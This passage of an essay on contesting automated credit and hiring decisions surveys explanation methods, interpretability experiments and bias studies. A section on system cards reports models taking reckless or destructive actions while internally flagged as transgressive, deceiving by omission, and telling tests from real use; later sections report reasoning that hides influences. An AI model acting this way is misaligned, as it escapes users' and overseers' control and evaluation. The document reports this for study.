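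In CK's case, D&B's formula could have been tested on each of the 25 comparable profiles, because a formula applies to everybody. If D&B had supplied a rule that held only for people very similar to CK, perhaps it could not have been tested on any of those profiles.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the law mostly requires explanations in situations where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, whereas an engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation.

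The bank can choose among several defensible methods, so it doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same prediction. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 inputs, while another method ranked the ninth highest. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. They also built an example with two population groups in which SHAP's attribution shifted almost completely from one input to the other, depending on whether the reference data included both groups or only one.

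The bank also chooses the model, and that choice can change the explanation. In a test on diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. In another test, SHAP explanations of a cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels, so a reader could hardly have used them to tell whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

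These experiments show how much freedom a lender has, but not whether lenders exploit it. A regulator could limit that freedom by prescribing the method and the comparison group before any dispute begins. It would be much harder to prescribe which of several equally accurate models the lender must use.

### An error somewhere nearby

Even an honest explanation of a badly behaved model may not show that a particular decision was wrong. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that this is a mathematical limit of the most popular explanation methods. The description fits *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, but the paper's result is more specific.

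The paper counts a refusal as wrong if, given the applicant's data, the true probability of repayment is above the lender's own threshold. It then assumes that an explanation conflicts with common sense and that common sense is right. For example, a counterfactual might show that the model refuses people with an income of 30,000 euros and approves otherwise identical people with 30,100. Both groups should get the same decision, so one of the decisions is wrong, but the wrong one may be the approval. If LIME shows that a higher income lowers the score when it should not, the model's estimate is off somewhere near the applicant, but this error may not affect any decision. Anchors have a similar limit. A footnote adds that even a version of SHAP built on counterfactuals cannot reliably detect nearby errors, because it relies heavily on results for people unlike the applicant.

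Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the lender repeats its training process 20 times with different random choices, and nine of the models approve the applicant while 11 refuse. Whichever answer is correct, at least nine models are wrong. A model picked at random from this group therefore has at least a 45% chance of being wrong about this applicant.
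- **Incorrect data.** The applicant proves that the lender has the wrong address history, and the model approves the corrected application.
- **Overlooked evidence.** The applicant shows that a stay in hospital caused the missed payment, which the one-unit formula could not take into account.

They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence, partly because Article 22 lets people express their point of view. Training extra models would cost money, and letting people query the model could expose trade secrets, but they argue that the right to contest a decision means little without this evidence, and that a company that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

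Freiesleben and colleagues say that standard explanations alone should not count as adequate compliance, whereas the CJEU thought a counterfactual might be enough. They also ask for more than Huang and Grote, who want only enough evidence to start a review. They set discrimination aside, although a single counterfactual can be strongest there.

### Ways around the limits

These results all concern what people can conclude from explanations without examining the model. An expert who can run the model can rerun the disputed application with a different surname or without the letter. The expert can also estimate general patterns. A random sample of 1,000 applications is usually enough to estimate the model's approval rate to within about three percentage points, however complicated the model is.

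Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this kind of access should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions. This is sound advice for examiners, but it leaves the applicant without an explanation. The applicant also needs a reason to ask for an examination. The lender's explanation can provide one, and the examiner can then test whether that explanation was accurate.

Disclosure to a court makes such an examination possible, but only for people whose cases reach court. *Explaining Credit Scores* criticizes the CJEU for denying applicants access to the formula, since professionals acting for them could have audited it, simplified it and helped them sue. The auditing results strengthen this criticism, because a consumer organization that has only its members' letters may never collect enough of them to expose a false explanation.

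Babic and Cohen (2024) go further and question whether the law should require explainability at all, arguing that current methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support legal judgments about it. EU legislators have already decided to require explainability, and lenders can respond by using a simpler model.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on people making high-stakes decisions to stop explaining black boxes and use models they could read. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that somebody who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is only disputing an approximation of the model. If the model is a short formula or a tree of a few questions, it can serve as its own explanation. That explanation satisfies the conditions in the theorems, and the applicant can calculate any comparison in the table of main reasons instead of accepting the one the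 lender chose.

A simpler model may be less accurate, and a three-number formula cannot process a letter about a hospital stay. A lender could have an employee read the letters and use the formula for everything else. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them between opposing parties. A lender could still choose whichever of several equally accurate formulas looks best in public, but applicants could at least see which one it had chosen and object to it.

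## What experiments inside networks have found

Besides rerunning a model with a different surname in the input, an examiner who has its weights can stop the computation partway, record what the network has calculated so far, change some of it and let the rest run. Much of mechanistic interpretability consists of experiments like this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess.

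### From activations to internal features

At each layer, a language model computes a list of activations, often several thousand numbers, for every word or piece of a word. These are easy to record but harder to interpret, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

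Researchers therefore look for combinations of numbers, which they call directions. The simplest method starts with a chosen concept, such as race. They average the activations for many applications with names common among Black Americans, do the same for those with names common among white Americans, and subtract one average from the other to get the direction.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the two groups' averages were (5, 2) and (1, 5). The difference is (4, −3), or (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. A new application with the activation (4, 3) scores 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4 along this direction. The group averages score 2.8 and −2.2, so the new application's score is closer to the first group's.

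This method finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, produces its own list of candidates. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few internal features from a list of thousands or millions, though the reconstruction is never perfect. Researchers read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, which is their interpretation of those passages. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, mentions labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

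### Testing whether a feature matters

A feature can respond to certain names without influencing the answer. Researchers test for influence by changing the feature and seeing what happens to the output.

One experimental method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model refuses an application that includes the sentence about the hospital but approves it when that sentence is removed. If copying one layer's activation from the refused run into the approved run turns the approval into a refusal, that activation carries information that matters to the decision.

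Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, or neutralize the direction by moving every application to the same score along it. The formula for neutralizing is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, v · u is the score along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' scores. In the example, b is 0.3 and the new application scored 1.4, a difference of 1.1. Subtracting 1.1u changes the activation from (4, 3) to (3.12, 3.66), which scores 0.3. This direction then no longer gives later layers information about which group the name suggested, although other directions may still carry it.

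A finding of this type reports only what share of decisions changed when researchers changed a particular direction at a particular layer. It does not describe the other steps between the input and the output.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

An attribution graph is meant to connect those steps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, explains that the graphs describe a "replacement model", in which more readable components imitate part of the original network. Haiku's replacement model had 30 million of these components, called features.

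The researchers run a prompt through the replacement model and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, delete the ones that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completed with "Austin". The model could have memorized the answer or worked it out in two steps. The graph showed this route:

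1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favor naming a capital.
3. These and the Texas features together activate features that favor the word "Austin".

The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined the two-step route with a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before testing the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model produced other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

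This is strong evidence that the Texas step is real. But the case is about as easy as possible, because anyone can guess in advance that finding Austin involves identifying Texas. A loan refusal would be harder to study, because nobody knows what its intermediate steps should be.

With training, a researcher can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours. The tests can take longer, and somebody must first build the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

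The method leaves two parts of the computation unexplained. The first is the difference between the replacement model and the original, which appears in the graph as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The second is attention, the operation that moves information from one word's position to another's, because the method copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph of a loan refusal might therefore show that an illness feature lowered the rating, but not why the model drew on the sentence about the hospital. Later work has begun to trace attention too.

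Each graph also covers only one word or piece of a word. One graph may be enough for a rating between 0 and 100, but a written explanation of the refusal would need a separate graph for every word.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that faithfully describing the model's mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large graph. The diagram of the Dallas example is short and understandable only because the researchers chose to leave out nearly everything.

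### What Anthropic has looked for in larger models

Anthropic now analyzes the internals of much larger models and reports the results in its system cards. It does this to find dangerous behavior, not to explain decisions about people.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on such analyses, in which Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale in transcripts from the model's training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and then estimated which features had influenced the output. In an earlier card, Anthropic monitored features to investigate cases where a model had deceived by leaving out information.

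According to the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. Anthropic reports that its internal analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it carries them out. The word "aware" is an interpretation, since researchers can measure only whether patterns they associate with wrongdoing are active at the time. Still, a user who saw only the actions might have thought the model had misunderstood.

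Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on the model's behavior so far. This could matter to regulators because authorities and researchers often test for discrimination by submitting invented applicants. If a model processes these applicants differently from real ones, the test may not show how it treats real people.

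Outside experts can rarely repeat such work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods require direct access to weights and activations, which companies usually withhold for their most powerful models. An expert could download the weights of Kimi K3, but would still need the equipment to run the model and the skill to analyze it.

### Race and gender in simulated hiring

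Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the experiment closest to a discrimination case, reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave language models 111 real IT résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

In this simple setting, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B, for example, went from a gap of 2 points to an 11-point gap in favor of Black candidates. All the gaps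 favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's company description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks next used a separate set of invented scenarios to derive directions for race and gender inside four open models. They then neutralized those directions at every layer and every word. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

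Another test by Karvonen and Marks shows what internal evidence can add. They removed the candidates' names and instead mentioned the alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. The models favored the Howard and Morehouse candidates.

Neutralizing the race direction removed most of the gap, and that direction came from data that had nothing to do with these colleges. This makes it much more likely that the models treated the college as a sign of race. Changing the college on the résumé cannot settle that question, because an employer could reply that these colleges differ in more than race. The same experiment could help somebody who suspects that a lender's model uses an address in this way.

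The result does not hold for other models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that models favoring Black-coded names also tended to favor female-coded ones, but one model favored white-coded and male-coded names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Batista and Chintalapudi, 2026) tested four models with résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, title and pronouns. Making these male raised the estimate for a candidate in three of the models when the instruction described a regular recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert.

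Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a way a name could affect a hiring decision. They compared activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners, and called the difference an expertise direction. The unmodified Gemma-2-2B, a small model, recommended hiring about 50% of candidates. Adding the direction raised this to 75%, and subtracting it lowered it to 25%.

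Fuentes and Mueller report that scores along such directions differed between demographic groups even where hiring rates did not. The evidence is uneven. According to a caption, their other experiment, in which models answered work-related questions, found no significant differences by race or gender. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher "expertise" scores than accepted ones, so the label may not describe what the direction does in that model.

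### Race in simulated lending

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five open models from mid-2024 to set mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants. Each applicant appeared once as Black and once as white, with the same income, credit score and other financial details. Every model's average rate was higher for the Black versions, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

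They then derived a race direction and used it to steer the models. The table gives the average size of the difference between the two versions, regardless of which paid more.

| Model | Difference before steering, in basis points | Difference after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.5 | 6.1 |

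The reduction averaged about a third across all their tests. These figures are probably optimistic, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the steering strength that gave the smallest difference on the same applicants. They also steered the model for only one of the two groups. A lender that copied this approach would have to know each applicant's race and treat people differently because of it, which could itself be unlawful. Karvonen and Marks's method avoids this problem by applying the same change to everyone.

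Cook and Kazinnik also replaced the statement of race with the name of a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black. The race direction responded strongly to the university's name and hardly at all to the rest of the sentence.

A model can also represent race and still make equal decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.27% of those with typically white names.

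Inside the network, however, the average difference in activations between the two groups grew from layer to layer until the last one, where it shrank to almost nothing. Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applications with white-associated names and added a multiple of this difference to their activations. In the middle layers, the strongest setting turned almost all the approvals into refusals. As a check, they repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and it had much less effect.

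Steering in the opposite direction did not turn a significant number of refusals into approvals. The effect was also lopsided in a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, but there the decisions that changed were mainly on applications with Black-associated names.

The strongest setting added 40 times the average difference. That difference is about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so the intervention added roughly 40%, far more than a name normally would. The experiment shows that amplifying race information inside the model can change a decision, but not that race changed any of the original decisions. The equal approval rates suggest that race had little effect on those decisions overall.

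The hidden information can still be a risk. Tripathy and Buckmann had another language model search for instructions that would make Gemma discriminate. The most effective one didn't mention race, but told Gemma to prefer applicants whose overall presentation, including their name and region, resembled that of successful past borrowers. Gemma then approved about 38% of applications with white-associated names and 10% of those with Black-associated names. A lender could conceivably write a similar instruction without meaning to discriminate, so an audit of the model with one instruction may not cover its use with another.

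### What the stated reasons left out

Lenders and employers who use a model's own reasons as the explanation may miss the influence of race or gender. When interview rates differed, Karvonen and Marks looked for mentions of race or gender in the model's reasons, using keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name suggested a different race or gender, and found that its visible reasoning never acknowledged either.

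The study examined the reasons given by closed models but changed the internals of open ones. It therefore does not show, in any single model, both a race direction that affected the decision and a stated reason that concealed it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions without looking inside them. They varied one detail at a time and recorded which details shifted decisions but rarely appeared in the models' stated reasons. In 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked them to a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable weakness in the other.

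Some models also favored applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English, by about two to five points, but their output did not mention this. The refused applicant in the running example wrote the letter in German, a second language, so the model's explanation might cite the missed payment when better German would have secured the loan.

Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception to this pattern. It mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models, sometimes to call them irrelevant. Whether a model mentions a detail doesn't prove whether that detail affected its output.

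American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing an application. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran nearly 268,000 evaluations based on real mortgage applications. Four open models selected reasons for refusal that matched the actual lenders' reasons poorly, and often slightly worse for applications from mostly minority neighborhoods. A mismatch does not make a model's reason false, because the model may have decided on different grounds than the lender. But a lender could not assume that a reason code means the same thing from a model as from an underwriter.

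### Which legal questions this can answer

Internal experiments are most useful when a court has a specific suspicion. Investigators can often settle whether a protected characteristic affected a model's decisions by changing the application and running the model again, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Access to the model's internals helps answer further questions, such as whether the model used a college or an address as a substitute for race, and whether the gap in its decisions disappears once it can no longer use that information.

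Evidence that a model merely represents race is much weaker. Gemma represented race while approving both groups equally often. A regulator may still want to know this, because a new instruction could cause the approval rates to differ, but a refused applicant would need to show that the representation affected the outcome.

An expert could also try this on a single decision. Section 1 left open whether the sentence about the hospital helped the applicant by excusing the missed payment or hurt the applicant by revealing an illness. Deleting the sentence cannot settle this, because it removes both the excuse and the illness. The expert could instead leave the letter unchanged, neutralize a direction for illness and see whether the rating rises. This would work only if the direction captured the illness but not the excuse, which the expert would have to test on other letters.

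Even a clear result would answer only one question about the refusal. If illness made no difference, the applicant still wouldn't know how the model had weighed the income, the missed payment and the rest of the letter. None of these hiring and lending studies traced a decision from the application to the output. They mostly measured average effects over many applications, whereas the CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure that produced one person's result.

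Attribution graphs come closer in form to a legally adequate description, but much of the research on language models still concerns small models and predictions of a single next word. Orgad and colleagues add that the results are often useless to outsiders. They give the example of a developer who learns that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". This finding would be even less useful to a refused applicant than to the developer.

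Courts should be particularly careful with negative results. Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to search four layers of Gemma and found no feature for race, although their steering experiments had shown that the model contained information about race. They suggest that the model may spread this information over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small. A lender's expert who used only this method could truthfully tell a court that they had found no race feature.

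## Tests of whether explanations match the computation

A positive finding can mislead a court as easily as a negative one. Suppose an expert reports that the lender's model first estimates how reliable an applicant is and then sets the rating accordingly. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the expert has to show that the model takes these steps, not just that they would produce the right ratings.

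### One network, thousands of explanations

A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behavior of the whole. Researchers usually interpret a circuit's components to try to explain that behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria single out one such explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

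Their main example takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A lender could use such a network to flag contradictions, where either the application form or the credit file shows a missed payment but the other does not. At least two procedures give the right answer:

- Check whether at least one document shows a missed payment, check whether both do, and flag the application if at least one does but not both.
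- Check whether only the form shows one, check whether only the file does, and flag the application if either is the case.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly in the network, which had two hidden layers of three units each. On average, 536 sets of logical steps fitted each circuit, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two candidate procedures and searched for parts of the network that behaved accordingly when altered. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network.

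Some of these explanations differed only in which units carried out the same steps, which no applicant would care about, but often the steps themselves differed. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

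Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts and helps control the network. This is convincing for the flagging network, because the applicant can remove the flag under either procedure by getting one of the documents corrected. It is less convincing when an intermediate step could itself be unlawful. If one account of a refusal includes an inference that the applicant is ill and another does not, the applicant's case may depend on which account is true.

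These were toy networks, and later work looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behavior, because a large network has so many combinations of parts that some give nearly identical results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. If lending models behave the same way, multiple explanations are most likely to fit borderline refusals, which people have most reason to contest.

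*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits that looked different did the same job, so each search for a circuit apparently found one of several interchangeable versions. Two experts could then disagree about where a procedure is located but agree on what it does.

### What two experts would file

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how far two competent experts would agree if they examined the same model with the same software but chose different, defensible settings. The model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the bank, and Ben gave a form to" with the right name.

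A program turned each circuit into a standard statement, modeled on the AI Act's Annex IV, that gave the layers that mattered most and the size of the circuit. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these combinations chosen at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

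Much of the disagreement came from the size of the circuits, which depends on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. The circuits also agreed with each other more than random circuits of the same size did. But they were not interchangeable, because although any two tended to get a similar number of sentences right, they agreed on which sentences hardly more than chance would predict.

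Because a refused applicant has no use for a statement about layers, Mahale also produced statements for affected people, which begin with the part of the input that mattered most. Even in the simplest version, with only two possible statements, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs. This result should worry lenders more, because applicants will ask which part of their application mattered most. The percentages come from one small model and one task, and may be higher or lower for a lender's model.

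The examples used in the search, as well as the settings, can make the result unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes stability guarantees as a remedy.

### Mappings that fit anything

Researchers who start with a candidate procedure test it with activation patching. Suppose the procedure for judging an application includes the step "Is there a missed payment?" A program first learns a mapping between the network's activations and the steps of the procedure, to find the part of the activations that supposedly holds the answer. The researchers then swap that part for the corresponding part from an application with the opposite answer, and check whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

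Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any procedure for a task fits any network that performs the task, so passing this test is not evidence that the network uses that procedure. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer still distinguishes all inputs and can still lead to any output. In effect, the mapping can identify the input, compute the procedure's answer, and set activations that produce that answer.

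They then tested the procedure on completing sentences with the right name. With a flexible mapping, it scored 100% on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

Better controls can detect this problem. The score was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the data used to learn the mapping. Allowing only linear mappings, which just rotate the activations, also gave results that followed the model's real ability more closely. However, Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason for preferring linear mappings, and a follow-up has shown that these mappings are not reliable either.

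The problem can arise in an activation with just two numbers. Suppose the left number is 3 if the applicant's letter mentions an illness and −3 if it doesn't, and no later layer uses this number. The model approves the applicant if the right number is positive and refuses if it is negative. An applicant whose letter mentions no illness has the activation (−3, 1) and one whose letter mentions an illness has (3, 1), so the model approves both.

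Suppose a mapping wrongly treats the direction (1, −1) as "illness". Copying the ill applicant's position along this direction into the healthy applicant's run adds (3, −3), which gives (0, −2), a refusal. The expert would conclude that illness turns approvals into refusals, even though the model ignores it. Editing the letter and running the model again would expose the mistake.

In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues found false features of this type in real language models, using mappings slightly more flexible than a rotation. In one model, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". English verbs do not depend on the subject's gender, and the model did not choose them that way.

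Their other example was less obviously absurd. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, and a natural guess is that it carries the one, as children learn to do at school. The mapping located a feature for carrying. Copying "nothing to carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps like this generally worked. But when they removed the part of the activation that contained the feature, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model hardly needed it. (Other parts may have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence and not proof.)

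A successful intervention shows that researchers can control an output through some part of the network, but not that the model normally uses that part. Karvonen and Marks's hiring result is stronger evidence of normal use than most, because their intervention nearly closed a gap in the models' actual decisions.

### Sparse autoencoders without an answer key

Nobody has a list of a language model's true internal features to check a sparse autoencoder against, so researchers measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations and whether another language model can describe when each feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many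 settings, the features from the random copies scored about as well on these measures as those from the trained models.

Features found in trained models may still be meaningful. In the random copies, a feature typically responded to one word or piece of a word, which is easy to describe. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this difference and routinely comparing results with a random network.

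In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoders instead of the models. They fixed one component at random values, or let it move only slightly from them, and trained the rest as usual. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted changes to the model's output, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

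They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which features the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%. All four recovered mostly the most common features. If that is also true of real models, an expert is most likely to miss the reason for a refusal when the reason involves something unusual, such as a rare illness.

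In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. The test included kinds of requests, and ways of disguising them, that were absent from the training examples. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted directly to labeled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of requests. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

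The team decided to give research on autoencoders a lower priority, although they had helped it notice misleading differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could do this too, and that adding autoencoders to other methods did not consistently improve predictions.

The comparison somewhat favors the linear probe because it learns from labeled examples, while an autoencoder has to find the concept without labels. But a court's expert will often know what to look for, such as signs of race or illness, and in that case should probably start with a probe. The expert would still have to test whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

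### Choosing between explanations that fit

If several explanations fit, an expert needs reasons to prefer one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws a list of such reasons, which it calls explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science. It cites a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory accounts.

To be considered at all, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must refer to real parts of the model, give a chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out to be false. Of the explanations that qualify, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer those that are simple, succeed on data nobody used to construct them, and are hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity:

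hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term measures how well the explanation fits the data, and k(E) measures how complicated it is. Suppose an account of the lender's model gives a 90% probability to the outcome it predicts for each application. Correcting one wrong prediction raises the first term by log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits. If stating the exception "unless the letter mentions a hospital" takes 20 bits, the exception must correct at least seven predictions to be worth adding. An expert who adds it only to fit the disputed refusal makes the account worse.

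The criteria will not always identify a single best explanation, because different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see most promise in compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network. A better explanation yields a stronger guarantee with less computation. When they wrote, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

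### The model's account of itself

A lender can obtain an explanation with far less effort by asking the model for one. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. But their attribution graph showed one path that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. The model had given the textbook explanation of addition, presumably because its training data contained many such explanations.

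Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps can omit something that changed the answer, even though each new word depends on the text already written. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so more detail did not mean the reasoning was complete.

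Both models are now old, and their percentages should not be applied to current ones, but the omissions have continued. In the 2026 loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely mentioned religion even when religion had changed its decision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on their own, still lists stated reasoning that does not reflect the actual computation as a known failure.

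These tests can catch an omission only if the researchers already suspect the influence, so a model that mentions every planted hint might still leave out an influence they didn't test. Written reasoning can still be useful for other purposes, such as when developers monitor it for signs of dangerous behavior.

Asking the model for a counterfactual seems safer, because anyone can check the answer by running the model on the changed input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested this with several language models. The changes the models suggested usually reversed the decision but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to suggest changes too small to reverse it.

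A refused applicant could therefore be told that an income of 90 would have been enough when 40 would have been, which is true but nearly useless. The applicant could also be told that 32 would have been enough when it would not, and so reapply and be refused again. A lender can easily avoid passing on the false answer by testing it, and can find a better one with an ordinary search, using the model's own answer only as a starting point.

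### What a court's expert could check

Suppose the lender tells the court that its model refused the applicant because of the missed payment and that the letter made no difference. An expert with access to the model can test this explanation in four ways, whether a research team or the model itself produced it.

The expert can begin by writing down what the account predicts for each of, say, 200 new applications before running the model on them. Some should be applications on which rival accounts disagree, such as those with the same payment record but different letters. The expert should then compare the number of correct predictions with a baseline. If the model refuses 70% of these applications, always predicting refusal will give 140 correct answers and 60 errors. An account that predicts 170 decisions correctly halves those errors to 30.

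Passing this test supports the account as a forecast of what the model does, which may be all a court needs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that observations can show whether a forecast is right without showing whether the explanation behind it is. If the applicant would have got the loan without the sentence about the hospital, that remains true whichever circuit was responsible.

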